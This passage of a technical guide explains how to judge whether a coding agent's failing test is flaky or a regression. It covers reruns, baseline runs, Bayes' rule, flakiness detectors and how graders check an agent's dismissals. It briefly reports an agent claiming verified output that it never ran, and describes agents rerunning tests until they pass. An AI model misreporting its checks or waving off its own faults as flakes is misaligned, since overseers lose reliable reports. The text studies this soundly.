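Flaky failures often have a common cause, so a dozen tests can fail together even when the new code has broken nothing. Such a run is weaker evidence of a bug in the new code than it would be if flaky tests failed independently. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 10,000 test runs for each of 24 Java projects and grouped flaky tests that tended to fail in the same runs. Of the 810 flaky tests, 606 (75%) belonged to a group. There were 45 groups, averaging 13.5 tests each.

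In one project, two login tests failed in exactly the same 8 runs out of 10,000, both with the error "connection refused". If the failures had been independent, the two tests would have failed together about once in 1.6 million runs.

Parry and colleagues then read samples of the error messages to find out what the tests in each group had in common. Network problems contributed to 25 of the 45 groups, and faulty outside services or software packages to 14. Tests that left files behind contributed to 5.

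The 75% is an average over very uneven projects. Twelve of the 22 projects with flaky tests had no groups, and three large projects supplied two-thirds of the grouped tests. The figure also describes only flaky tests, so it doesn't give the probability that a given set of simultaneous failures is flaky. A regression can also cause many tests to fail at once. If the agent breaks the shop's payment module, every test that involves a purchase may fail.

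The dependencies that failing tests share are a better clue to the cause than the number of failures. Suppose an agent edits the payment module, and the checkout, refund and subscription tests all time out. All three use both that module and the payment company's practice server, so either could be at fault. The agent could run a test that contacts the server without using the module. If that test also times out, the server is the more likely cause. If it passes quickly, the agent has more reason to suspect its own edit.

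### Flaky tests that agents write

Sometimes the agent has just written the failing test. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents' proposed changes with 24,941 from people's, analysing only the Python code. A program searched the files for calls often associated with flakiness, such as those that pause for a fixed time, generate random numbers, get the current time or open files. It found an average of 0.435 per file in the agents' work and 0.301 in the people's. In a random sample of agents' files the same size as the human set, the average was 0.41.

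Agents used random numbers, checked the current time and opened files more often than people did. People used fixed pauses slightly more often.

These calls can make a test flaky, but they don't always. A test can open a file safely, and a random number generator with a fixed seed produces the same numbers on every run. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run samples of the suspicious tests 100 times each, but they report no results from those runs. Agents' files might also contain more suspicious calls simply because more of those files contain real tests. The program recognised assertions (the statements that check a result) in 16% of the agents' files and 7% of the files written by people.

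The comparison is a reason to check agents' tests for flakiness, but it doesn't show that agents write more flaky tests than people do. When an agent calls its own new test flaky, it may well be right, but the flakiness is then part of its change, so it still has to fix it.

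## Testing the claim with reruns and baseline runs

Designing an experiment for a particular cause requires a guess about what that cause is. An agent can rerun a test or run it on the old code (a baseline run) without such a guess, so these two checks suit almost any dismissal. They usually take only a few commands, but agents in FeatureArc made a baseline run before only 7.2% of their dismissals. Interpreting the results is harder, because both a pass and a failure can be weaker evidence than they seem.

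### Five steps

An agent can work through the following steps in order and stop when one of them settles the question.

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the log | What failed, where, and whether the test ran at all | The cause, if several causes give the same message |
| 2. Run the test on the old code | That the failure is older than the change, if the same error keeps appearing | Whether the change also contains a bug of its own |
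| 3. Rerun the test on the new code | That the test doesn't fail every time, if any run passes | Whether the change introduced an intermittent fault |
| 4. Compare failure rates over many runs of both versions | That failures became more common after the change | Whether a small difference is real |
| 5. Consult the test's history | How often the test normally fails | Whether today's failure is one of the normal ones |

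The agent should note the exact error in the log and the line where the test stopped, so that it can recognise the same failure later. If the log shows a missing package, the test may never have reached the shop's code, and the agent should fix the machine's setup before it runs anything else.

A baseline run needs the code from before the agent made any changes. A separate copy of the old code is safer than undoing the edits in place, since a leftover file from the new version could change the result. The machine, the installed software and the order of the tests should stay the same. An agent can avoid much of this trouble by running the tests before its first edit and recording which ones fail.

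Comparing the two sets of results can produce false regressions if a test's name changes between runs. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a program that compared test results from before and after developers' proposed changes. For projects in the language Go, the program identified tests by their full names, some of which included a random number or a temporary network port that could differ in each run. When a name changed, the program counted the old name as a missing test and the new name as a new test, and reported regressions where nothing had changed. Switching to stable names corrected 1,051 verdicts.

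If the shop's checkout test also fails on the old code with the same error, the gift-card change probably didn't cause that failure, but it could still contain a bug. For example, if a broken basket page stops the test before payment, neither run reaches the payment code.

If the test passes on the old code, it was not failing consistently before the change. But a test that fails by chance in one run out of ten will pass on the old code nine times out of ten, whether or not the change broke anything. One passing baseline run can't distinguish a regression from a flaky failure, so the agent also has to rerun the test on the new code.

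### What repeated failures show

Suppose the checkout test has always failed by chance in 10% of runs, and that before the agent ran it, there was a 2% chance that the gift-card change had broken the checkout completely. In 1,000 such situations, the change would be at fault in 20, and the test would fail in all 20. It would also fail by chance in 98 of the other 980. After one failure, the probability of a regression is therefore 20 in 118, or about 17%.

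The same reasoning, known as Bayes' rule, works for any number of failures. If *r* is the initial probability of a regression that makes the test fail every time, *f* is the flake rate (the chance of a flaky failure in one run), and *n* is the number of failures in a row, the probability of a regression becomes

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *f*ⁿ).

A second failure raises the probability to 67% and a third to 95%. The 2% starting probability is only an illustration, and an agent that has just rewritten the payment module should probably start higher. Starting from 20%, one failure raises the probability to 71% and two raise it to 96%.

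The formula assumes that chance failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Shared causes, such as the network problems that Parry and colleagues found behind many groups of flaky tests, break this assumption because they can also make several runs of one test fail. If the practice server is down for an hour, three reruns in five minutes add almost no evidence beyond the first failure.

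The table compares three tests, each starting from a 2% chance of a regression. The first fails independently in 10% of runs. The second also fails in 10% of runs, but half of those failures come from outages that outlast all the reruns. The third, the token-swap test that Gültekin and colleagues found in the osmosis-frontend project, failed in 44 of 47 runs.

| Failures in a row | Independent failures, 10% | Half from long outages, 10% | Token-swap test, 94% |
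|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 28% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 29% | 2.8% |

With long outages, the probability stays at about 29% no matter how many times the agent reruns the test in one session. The agent can learn more by alternating between runs of the old and new code. If the old code keeps passing and the new code keeps failing within the same few minutes, an outage is an unlikely explanation.

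*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter form of this check, which Google uses to confirm that a change broke a test. The engineers run the old and new versions in both orders and look for a pass on the old version and a failure on the new one each time. They repeat the whole check 17 hours later. A temporary problem is unlikely to produce that pattern twice.

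Repeated failures of the token-swap test are very weak evidence of a regression. At its usual failure rate of 44/47, the test would fail five times in a row with probability (44/47)⁵, or about 72%, even without a regression. An agent that started with a 2% probability of a regression would need 104 failures in a row to reach 95%, which would take more than two and a half hours with a 90-second timeout. One pass would rule out a permanent break, but at the usual rate a pass takes about 16 runs on average.

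Few tests fail that often, but a second failure is still a poor reason to stop rerunning. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) studied 52,610 builds that developers had rerun in open-source Java projects. In 35,634 of them (68%), some part of the build both passed and failed on the same code. In 10,406 of those cases, the result changed only after more than one rerun, and a few took as many as 20. Developers probably chose to rerun these builds because they already suspected a flaky failure, so the figures don't give the odds for an ordinary failure.

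### What a passing rerun shows

A single pass rules out a regression that makes the test fail every time, but not an intermittent fault that the change introduced.

Suppose the gift-card code contains a race (a concurrency fault) that makes the checkout test fail 30% of the time, so a rerun passes 70% of the time. If the change is harmless and the test still has its old 10% flake rate, a rerun passes 90% of the time. These pass rates are so close that one passing rerun is almost no evidence against the race.

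The original failure is stronger evidence, because it was three times as likely with the race as without it. Taken together, a failure and then a pass are

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 2.3

times as likely if the race exists. An agent that started with a 2% suspicion of a race should now put it at about 4.5%. The agent would need five passes in a row to cancel out the first failure.

Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) reports that engineers tend to trust a passing test, but retry a failing one and consider the failure flaky if a later run passes. Facebook's engineers had no good theoretical explanation for this habit.

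Automatic reruns can let a race through in the same way. Chromium's CI, which Haben and colleagues studied, would block a race only if the first run and all five reruns failed. For a race that fails 30% of the time, that would happen about once in 1,400 builds. One respondent in *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of OpenStack, describes people who blindly repeated the tests until they got lucky and could merge, which made the fault everyone's problem.

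### Comparing failure rates

Running both versions several times separates most of the possibilities.

| Situation | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| The change broke the test completely | Passes, apart from any old flakiness | Always fails |
| The change added an intermittent fault | Fails rarely or never | Fails more often |
| The test was already flaky | Fails sometimes | Fails about as often |
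| The test was already broken, or the machine lacks something | Always fails | Always fails |

The hard part is distinguishing a new intermittent fault from old flakiness. Suppose the checkout test fails in 0 of 20 runs on the old code and 6 of 20 on the new code. If the change made no difference, the six failures could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that all six would land on the new code by chance:

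(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) × (16/36) × (15/35) ≈ 0.01.

This is good evidence that the change made the test less reliable. If each version ran five times and the test failed twice on the new code and never on the old, the evidence would be much weaker, because the probability that both failures would land on the new code by chance is (5/10) × (4/9), or about 0.22.

A test that was already flaky needs more runs. Suppose the gift-card race raised its failure rate from 10% to 30%, and the test failed in 2 of 20 runs on the old code and 6 of 20 on the new. Even if the new code had no effect, a difference at least that large in the same direction would appear about 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the race at the usual 5% significance threshold, the agent would need roughly 60 runs of each version. At up to 30 seconds a run, those would take up to an hour.

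An unbroken series of passes on the old code can also mislead. If a test fails with probability *p* in each run, the probability of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent would need to run a test 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. After 20 straight passes, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Gültekin and colleagues ran each test 500 times when they built their collection, which gives a 99.3% chance of catching a flaky test with a 1% failure rate. They also cite an earlier project that ran test suites 10,000 times and still missed some flaky tests.

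The agent should decide how many runs to make before it starts, and report all of them. If it reruns the test until it passes, it can eventually call almost any intermittent fault an old flake. A report such as "failed 2 of 5 runs with my change and 0 of 5 without it" doesn't settle whether the change caused the failures, but it gives the shop's owners evidence they can use.

### Scores from past results

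A project's past test results can provide a flake rate without new runs. Several companies summarise these results in a score for each test.

Kowalczyk, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and Ranking Flaky Tests at Apple*, used two measures. The flip rate is the share of consecutive results that change from pass to fail or back:

flip rate = number of changes / (number of runs − 1).

Entropy measures how mixed the results are, regardless of their order. If *p* is the share of passes and *q* the share of failures, then

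entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*.

The measure is 0 when every result is the same and 1 when half are passes and half are failures.

| History | Flip rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five passes, then five failures | 0.11 | 1 |
| Ten results that alternate between pass and fail | 1 | 1 |
| The token-swap test: 44 failures and 3 passes | At most 0.13 | 0.34 |

The first history looks like a regression halfway through and the second like a flaky test. Only the flip rate distinguishes them. The token-swap test scores fairly low on both measures because a test that nearly always fails seldom changes its result, so a low score doesn't show that a test is reliable.

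Kowalczyk and colleagues applied the scores to two large services at Apple and reported a 44% reduction in flakiness, with less than a 1% loss in fault detection. This suggests the scores are useful for deciding which tests to repair or set aside, which is a different task from judging a single failure.

A test's behaviour changes over time, so recent results deserve more weight. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (Gruber, Heine and colleagues, 2023) gave more weight to recent flips between passing and failing, and combined them with the number of changes developers had made to source files in the past 54 days and the number of files changed in the latest proposal. The best model scored 95.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flaky tests and false alarms. Without information about code changes, the best score was 82.4%. The study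 used 100 flaky and 100 stable tests from one industrial project, so flaky tests were much more common than they would be in most projects.

The company in that study already had a simpler rule. Its dashboard listed a test as flaky if the test had failed at least once in its last 400 runs, but never five times in a row. A test with both passes and a streak of five failures counted as "mostly broken". The token-swap test would almost certainly count as mostly broken.

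For each test, Facebook (now Meta) estimates *b*, the probability that the test is in a "bad state", meaning that the code or outside conditions make it fail every time. It also estimates *f*, the probability that the test fails when it could have passed on the same code under the same conditions, and calls this the probabilistic flakiness score. If Facebook retries a failed test once and nothing else changes between the runs, *b* and *f* give the probability of each result.

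| Result | Probability | If *b* is 2% and *f* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*) | 88.2% |
| Fails, then passes | (1 − *b*) × *f* × (1 − *f*) | 8.8% |
| Fails twice | *b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*² | 3.0% |

Facebook estimates the values of *b* and *f* that best explain a test's actual results. The method also estimates how uncertain those values are, which matters for a test with a short history. If a perfectly reliable test fails for a week because of a bad setting, its flakiness score stays near zero.

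In the example, a bad state accounts for about two-thirds of the double failures, matching the earlier 67%. But a bad state can be a server outage rather than a broken change, so even a high *b* doesn't necessarily mean there is a regression. Facebook warns that the model can't determine whether the code, outside conditions or chance caused a particular failure.

Typical scores are still a useful starting point. Facebook found that the lowest achievable flakiness was well below 1% for unit tests, which check a small piece of code, but reached 10% for some frameworks that test a whole application. If a test has a flake rate of 0.5%, one failure raises the probability of a regression from 2% to about 80%. So "it's probably flaky" is a much weaker explanation for a unit test failure than for a failure of the shop's checkout test.

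Records of flaky tests can go out of date quickly. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, three trial runs of Consul, a networking tool, produced a list of 225 flaky tests, while ten runs in a calmer period produced 120. About 96% of the regressions that the researchers' program reported for Consul were false, and the researchers dropped the project.

Meta also uses test history before it assigns a failure to a coding agent. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based program that looks for intermittent failures and tries to find the change responsible, then passes the failure to an agent for repair. The agent still had trouble with flaky tests, and Meta built a more isolated environment for it after engineers complained.

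### Google's search for the guilty change

When an agent or a team has made many changes since a test last passed, comparing two versions doesn't show which change caused the failure. Google often faces this problem because it doesn't run every test after every change. The usual solution is a binary search, which tests the version in the middle, discards half of the changes and repeats. One flaky failure can make the search discard the half that contains the faulty change.

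Google's flake-aware method keeps a probability for every change, and another for "no culprit", meaning that the original failure was flaky. After each run, it updates them as follows:

- If the test fails at a version, the method multiplies the probabilities of all later changes, and of "no culprit", by the flake rate *f*.
- If the test passes, the method sets the probabilities of that change and all earlier ones to zero.
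- In both cases, it rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the shop has merged four changes since the checkout test last passed, and the test has a 10% flake rate. Version 2 is the code after the second change.

| Result | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | No culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fails at version 2 | 43.5% | 43.5% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
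| Passes at version 1 | 0% | 76.9% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Fails again at version 2 | 0% | 97.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

After three runs, the second change is the clear suspect. In practice, Google starts with unequal probabilities. It gives more weight to changes in files closely connected to the test and uses the test's history to set the probability of "no culprit".

Google then verifies a sample of the method's conclusions with many more runs. To make the probability of an unbroken series of flaky failures no greater than 1 − *C*, it needs

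log(1 − *C*) / log *f*

runs, rounded up. Henderson and colleagues set *C* at 99.999999%. For a test with a 10% flake rate, this means 8 runs. The token-swap test would need 280.

Henderson and colleagues compared their method with binary search on 13,600 test failures, about 40% of which were flaky. Every variant of their method was more accurate overall than every variant of binary search, including those that repeated each test several times. When a code change had caused the failure, the variant Google uses found that change about 97.5% of the time, versus 96.1% for a binary search that ran the test once per code version. Its advantage was larger when the original failure was flaky.

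*Flake-Aware Culprit Finding* (Dorward, Johnston and colleagues, 2021) states the assumption these results depend on, which is that a working test can fail by chance but a broken one can't pass by chance. A race condition violates this assumption because the test can pass even when the bug is present. Suppose the shop's second change introduced the race that makes the test fail 30% of the time. If the test happens to pass at version 2, the method sets the probability that this change is the culprit to zero, and no later failure can raise it.

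Google's verification relies on the same assumption, because it treats a failure as flaky if the test also passes on the version of the code where it failed. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how often the method clears a change that introduced an intermittent fault.

*Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026), a newer open-source tool, addresses this case by searching for the change that altered a test's failure rate, for example from never failing to failing 10% of the time. The user doesn't need to know either rate in advance. An agent that had made 30 commits could use it to find the one that raised the checkout test's failure rate from 10% to 30%, though a difference that small would still take many runs to detect.

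## Why a flaky label on a test does not settle a failure

Reruns take time, so researchers have built tools that look for flaky tests in other ways or make better use of each rerun. Many teams also keep lists of tests they already know to be flaky. An agent could cite either to dismiss a failure, for example by writing "the checkout test is known to be flaky". But most of these tools and lists only show whether a test can flake, and the shop's owners need to know whether the gift-card code caused today's timeout.

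### How the detectors work

DeFlaker is one of the few tools that judge individual failures, and it doesn't need to rerun the test. It records which lines of code each test runs and compares them with the lines changed since the last test run (Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues, 2024, *230,439 Test Failures Later*). If a test starts to fail but ran none of the changed lines, DeFlaker labels the failure flaky. Recording the lines makes tests up to 12% slower.

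This method can't settle a failure when the test ran changed code. The shop's checkout test uses the payment module, so it probably runs some of the agent's new lines, and its timeout could be either flaky or a real failure. DeFlaker can also label a failure flaky when the agent's change caused it. For example, if the agent's new test leaves a gift card in the shared basket, an old test of the basket page can fail without running any of the changed lines.

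iDFlakies, a tool for Java projects, judges tests by running them in different orders. Lam, Oei and colleagues (2019), in *iDFlakies*, describe four steps:

1. Run all the tests in their usual order, up to three times, and give up unless every test passes in at least one of those runs.
2. Run the tests in random orders, 20 times by default.
3. When a test fails, repeat the run up to that test, first in the order that failed and then in the usual order.
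4. If the test fails again in the first order and passes in the second, label it order-dependent. Otherwise, label it flaky for some other reason.

Lam and colleagues applied iDFlakies to 683 projects and found 422 flaky tests, about half of them order-dependent. The tool's first step makes it less useful to an agent with a failing test. If the gift-card change makes the checkout test fail every time, iDFlakies stops before trying the random orders. The agent could run it on the old code, but the result would describe how the test behaved before the change.

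FlakeFlagger predicts whether a test is flaky from features such as how long it takes, how much code it runs and whether it contains patterns associated with poor tests. Its training examples came from running each project's tests 10,000 times. Simpler vocabulary models count the words in a test's code and learn which are common in flaky tests. For example, many of Chromium's web tests call a function named "waitUntilDone", which a vocabulary model might treat as a sign of flakiness.

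Language-model classifiers take the test's code as input instead of counts of its words. One of them, Flakify, is a small language model, CodeBERT, trained further on tests labelled flaky or not flaky. The classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained only name the cause of flakiness in tests already known to be flaky. They have no output for a reliable test or a real failure.

| Detector | What it examines | What it judges |
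|---|---|---|
| DeFlaker | Whether the failing test ran any changed code | A failure |
| iDFlakies | Results from repeated runs in different orders | A test |
| FlakeFlagger | Running time, code coverage and patterns in the test | A test |
| Vocabulary models | Words in the test's code | A test |
| Flakify and similar language models | The test's code | A test |

A detector that examines only the test applies the same label to every failure of that test. If it correctly labels the checkout test flaky, the label will be the same whether the test failed because the practice server was slow or because the new payment code hangs.

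### A detector with 99% precision

Haben and colleagues measured what would happen if Chromium's developers ignored every failure that a vocabulary model called flaky. They collected 10,000 consecutive builds from March to December 2022, which contained 1,833,831 flaky failures and 17,171 "fault-triggering" failures. They used Chromium's rule, which counts a failure as flaky if the test passes on any of up to five reruns, and as fault-triggering if every rerun fails.

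Haben and colleagues trained the model on the first 8,000 builds and tested it on the last 2,000. Keeping the builds in order matters because developers can't train a model on failures that haven't happened yet. When they shuffled the data instead, the model appeared to perform much better than it really did.

| | Model answered "not flaky" | Model answered "flaky" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-triggering failures | 552 | 1,768 | 2,320 |
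| Flaky failures | 2,435 | 215,068 | 217,503 |

The model labelled 216,836 failures as flaky, and 215,068 of those labels were correct, a precision of 99.2%. It identified 98.9% of the flaky failures. But it also labelled 1,768 of the 2,320 fault-triggering failures (76.2%) as flaky, and developers who trusted it would have ignored those failures.

Of those 1,768 missed failures, 463 came from tests that had flaked during the training period. Their history was good reason to call them flaky, but these failures were caused by real faults. The other 1,305 came from tests with no record of flaking in that period, so in most of the misses the model had probably just mislabeled a test that wasn't flaky.

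### Why the precision is misleading

Almost all of Chromium's failures were flaky. Fault-triggering failures made up 0.9% of the total over the 10,000 builds and 1.1% in the 2,000 used for testing. A program that always answered "flaky" would have been right 98.9% of the time in the test builds while catching no faults. The trained model was right slightly less often, at 98.1%.

A more useful measure is how much a "flaky" answer changes the odds that a failure is real. The model gave that answer for 76.2% of fault-triggering failures and 98.9% of flaky ones. By Bayes' rule, the answer multiplies the odds of a real fault by

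0.762 / 0.989 ≈ 0.77.

Suppose the shop's agent initially thinks there is a 20% probability that its change broke the checkout, or odds of 1 to 4. If a detector as good as Chromium's labels the test flaky, the odds fall to 0.77 to 4, and the probability to about 16%. The agent has almost as much reason to investigate as before.

A record of recent flaking is somewhat better evidence. Haben and colleagues looked at the 35 builds before each failure and found that the test had flaked at least once in those builds for 87.9% of flaky failures and 45.3% of fault-triggering failures. Such a record roughly halves the odds of a real fault, which lowers the agent's estimate from 20% to about 11%. That is still high for a checkout that customers use to pay.

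Ignoring every test with a flaky record would also hide many faults. *The Importance of Accounting for Execution Failures when Predicting Test Flakiness* (2024), a later version of the study, reports that flaky tests reveal more than a third of all regression faults. But this figure (the 38.3% given earlier) counts tests, not faults, and several tests can expose the same fault.

Counting by build avoids that problem. In 2,415 builds, at least one test exposed a fault. In 1,766 of these (73%), every test that exposed a fault had also flaked in some other build. Developers who ignored all tests with a flaky record would have missed every fault exposed in those builds.

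### Training on failures instead of tests

Haben and colleagues then trained models on individual test runs, so that the same test could appear as flaky in one build and fault-triggering in another. The first of these models still used only the words in the test's code. The second also used how long the run took and how often the test had flaked recently.

To compare the models, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of all four numbers in the earlier table. If *a* is the number of faults caught, *b* the faults missed, *c* the flaky failures that the model mistook for faults, and *d* the flaky failures it recognised, the score is

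(*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √((*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) × (*a* + *c*) × (*b* + *d*)).

A perfect model scores 1. Random guessing scores about 0, and by convention so does a program that always gives the same answer.

In the next table, the counts for the two newer models are estimated from the published percentages. The last column shows how a "flaky" answer would change the shop agent's 20% suspicion if the model worked equally well there.

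| Model | Fault-triggering failures missed | False alarms | Correlation score | Suspicion after a "flaky" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "flaky" | 2,320 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Trained on tests | 1,768 (76.2%) | 2,435 | 0.20 | 16% |
| Trained on failures | About 470 (20.3%) | About 18,900 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Trained on failures, with run time and flake history | About 980 (42.3%) | About 2,800 | 0.42 | 10% |

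Training on failures greatly reduced missed faults but produced many more false alarms. Adding run time and flake history removed most of those alarms and raised the correlation score from 0.25 to 0.42, but also doubled the number of missed faults. A test's history of flaking makes its next failure look flaky even when the failure is real.

The model with the highest score is therefore not always the best to use. Compared with the model trained on failures alone, the highest-scoring model avoids about 16,100 needless investigations but misses about 510 more fault-triggering failures. That trade is worthwhile only if one missed failure does less harm than about 32 needless investigations. A broken checkout could easily do the shop more harm than that. Haben and colleagues concluded that neither model was good enough for Chromium to use.

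### Intermittent bugs count as flakes

These results depend on Chromium's rule for deciding which failures are real. As explained earlier, five reruns would almost never block a bug that makes a test fail 30% of the time, so the dataset would record its failures as flaky. A model that correctly called one of them a fault would be marked wrong, and a model trained on this data would learn to call such failures flaky.

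The distinction can be hard to make. Haben and colleagues describe a test of printing a very large image that timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 seconds when Chromium reran it, so Chromium labelled it flaky. The developers found that the test requested so much graphics memory that the browser's graphics process sometimes crashed. The test's result does vary on the same code, but somebody still has to decide whether the browser should crash when a page requests that much memory.

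The rule can also count a flaky test as a real failure if the test fails every rerun. The 76.2% is therefore how often the model missed failures that persisted through every rerun. The data can't identify intermittent bugs, so the rate at which the model missed them is unknown.

The study also covers only one project and one family of detectors. Haben and colleagues didn't test DeFlaker or FlakeFlagger because Chromium uses several programming languages, and recording which code each test runs would have added a lot of overhead.

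### What the test's code leaves out

Outside Chromium, detectors that read a test's code often score above 0.9 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flaky tests and false alarms. In July 2026, Gültekin and colleagues found that the high scores of several such detectors came mostly from how researchers had built and divided the data.

One problem was a programming error in Flakify's evaluation. Researchers usually divide their data into parts, train a model on all but one part, evaluate it on the part left out, and repeat with a fresh model for each part. Flakify's program reused the same model, so the model had already been trained on many of the tests used to evaluate it. Gültekin and colleagues fixed the error, then made the evaluation harder by using only projects absent from the model's training data.

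The table shows results on IDoFT, a public list of flaky tests, and on a collection of tests from FlakeFlagger's 10,000 runs. The columns use different versions of F1, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Evaluation of Flakify | IDoFT | FlakeFlagger's tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the programming error | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Error fixed | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Error fixed, projects the model hadn't seen | 0.80 | 0.07 |
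| Always answering "flaky" on those projects | 0.80 | 0.14 |

On unfamiliar projects, Flakify did no better than a program that labeled every test flaky. Such a program scores well on IDoFT because about 85% of the examples there are flaky.

A model could also score well on IDoFT by learning to recognise repairs, because the dataset's examples of reliable tests were flaky tests that developers had fixed. In one project, almost all the repaired tests contained the same added line, which reset a counter to zero. Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* that checking only for that line gave an F1 score of 96% on that project.

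Gültekin and colleagues removed the shortcut by replacing the repaired tests with tests that had given the same result in 500 runs. They then trained two detectors of the same type as Flakify. On projects the detectors hadn't seen, one found 2% of the flaky tests and the other 12%.

Code does reveal some kinds of flakiness. On another dataset, FlakeBench, the same two detectors found 261 of 263 flaky tests in unfamiliar projects. Gültekin and colleagues suggest these tests were easier to detect because the people who compiled FlakeBench kept only tests whose flakiness had a recognisable cause, such as relying on the order of an unordered collection.

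CodeBERT is a small model from 2020, so a larger one might do better. Berndt and colleagues gave tests from IDoFT and FlakeBench to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder, without training them for the task, and asked whether each test was flaky. They tried three prompts, one with six worked examples. The best correlation score was 0.27 on IDoFT and 0.17 on FlakeBench.

Only about 3% of the tests in FlakeBench are flaky, which again made false alarms common. With the worked examples, GPT-OSS-120b recognised 88% of the flaky tests, but only 6% of the tests it called flaky really were. When the researchers repeated the same prompt at the least random setting, up to 25% of a model's answers changed.

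All three models are old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. But even a better model can't tell from a test's code that it is flaky if the code contains no sign of it. Two reviewers each rated the same 50 flaky tests on how likely a skilled Java developer would be to recognise them as flaky from their code. Of the 100 ratings, 24 were "very unlikely".

The reviewers thought a developer would probably notice that a test of payment data compared two pieces of text whose fields had no guaranteed order. They thought a developer would probably miss the problem with the counter, because a function defined elsewhere changed it and nothing in the test's code showed this.

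A coding agent can look up such a function and run the test. In a few early trials by Berndt and colleagues, adding the relevant code improved the models' answers. But an agent that only reads the checkout test and decides that it "looks flaky" has no more evidence than these models had.

### Matching a new error to old ones

A developer who has seen the same error many times may recognise it. Alshammari and colleagues tested whether a program could do the same by comparing each new failure with earlier ones. This approach classifies each failure separately, so it can label one failure of a test as flaky and another failure of the same test as genuine.

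The study used 498 flaky tests from 22 Java projects. Its 80,530 flaky failures came from FlakeFlagger's 10,000 runs. To get real failures of the same tests, the study made small changes to the code, like those a programmer might make by mistake, and kept only the failures that recurred in all 20 reruns. This produced 149,909 real failures.

The simplest method labeled a failure flaky if its error type and stack trace (the list of functions running when the error occurred) matched those of an earlier flaky failure but not those of any real one. The 80,530 flaky failures had only 763 distinct patterns, but real failures often matched the same patterns.

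| Project | Flaky failures recognised | Real failures that matched a flaky one |
|---|---|---|
| WildFly | 38 of 50 | 0 of 4,364 |
| Java-WebSocket | 596 of 2,143 | 531 of 1,116 |
| HttpCore | 0 of 354 | 2,096 of 8,021 |
| All 22 projects | 37,204 of 80,530 | 8,587 of 149,909 |

The method worked best when the errors were specific. In the projects where flaky tests failed with an "unknown host" error, which means the program couldn't find another computer on the network, the method recognised nearly all of the flaky failures and mistook no real failures for flaky ones. But in three other projects, the same error appeared only in real failures. Assertion errors were among the hardest to classify, because they often show only that a result differed from the expected one.

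A second method gave more weight to words that were rare across the failures. On average, it recognised almost 99% of the flaky failures and mistook about 1% of the real ones for flaky. If the shop had a classifier this accurate, a "flaky" result would lower the agent's estimate of the chance that the failure is real from 20% to about 0.2%. But accuracy varied widely between projects, and in Java-WebSocket the method mistook 437 of 1,116 real failures for flaky ones.

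The study's task was also easier than an agent's. All the failures came from a single version of each project, and the second method used line numbers, which change when an agent adds code above them. The researchers had thousands of labelled examples of both kinds of failure.

The shop has very few past examples. Last month's two timeouts were both flaky, and no real fault has yet made the checkout test time out. If the gift-card code now hangs, the new timeout could match the old ones exactly, and the program would label it flaky because it has no example of a real fault causing that error. A baseline run doesn't depend on past examples, so the agent could still use one to find out whether the checkout works without its change.

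## How graders and overseers can judge a dismissal

A grader can check a dismissal by reading the agent's whole trajectory and rerunning the tests. The same evidence can help a team decide when to believe an agent, and help a company train agents to investigate failures before dismissing them.

### Grading one claim at a time

The shop agent's message made three claims about the timeout: the test is flaky, the network caused the failure, and the gift-card change had nothing to do with it. A grader should judge each one separately. It could work in four steps:

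1. Find every dismissal in the report and split it into claims.
2. Search the trajectory for a run that supports each claim.
3. Run the test several times on the old and new code, alternating between them.
4. Label each claim supported, unverified or contradicted.

The labels come from Wang and colleagues, who applied them by reading trajectories. A grader who reruns the test can also judge claims that the agent never checked.

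In step 2, a run counts only if the agent ran the right version of the code. *Knowing When to Stop*, a study of when coding agents should act and when they should hand a task back, accepts a claim of verification only if a relevant check ran after the last change to the source code. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the final file differed from every version the model had run.

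Suppose the grader runs the checkout test 20 times on each version. The test passes every time on the old code and fails 6 times on the new.

| Claim | What the grader finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The test is flaky | It both passes and fails on the new code | Supported |
| The network caused the timeout | No run separates the network from the payment code | Unverified |
| The failure is unrelated to the change | 0 of 20 runs fail on the old code, 6 of 20 on the new | Contradicted |

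The grader should record separately that the agent checked none of this. Otherwise a lucky guess and a checked claim would get the same label.

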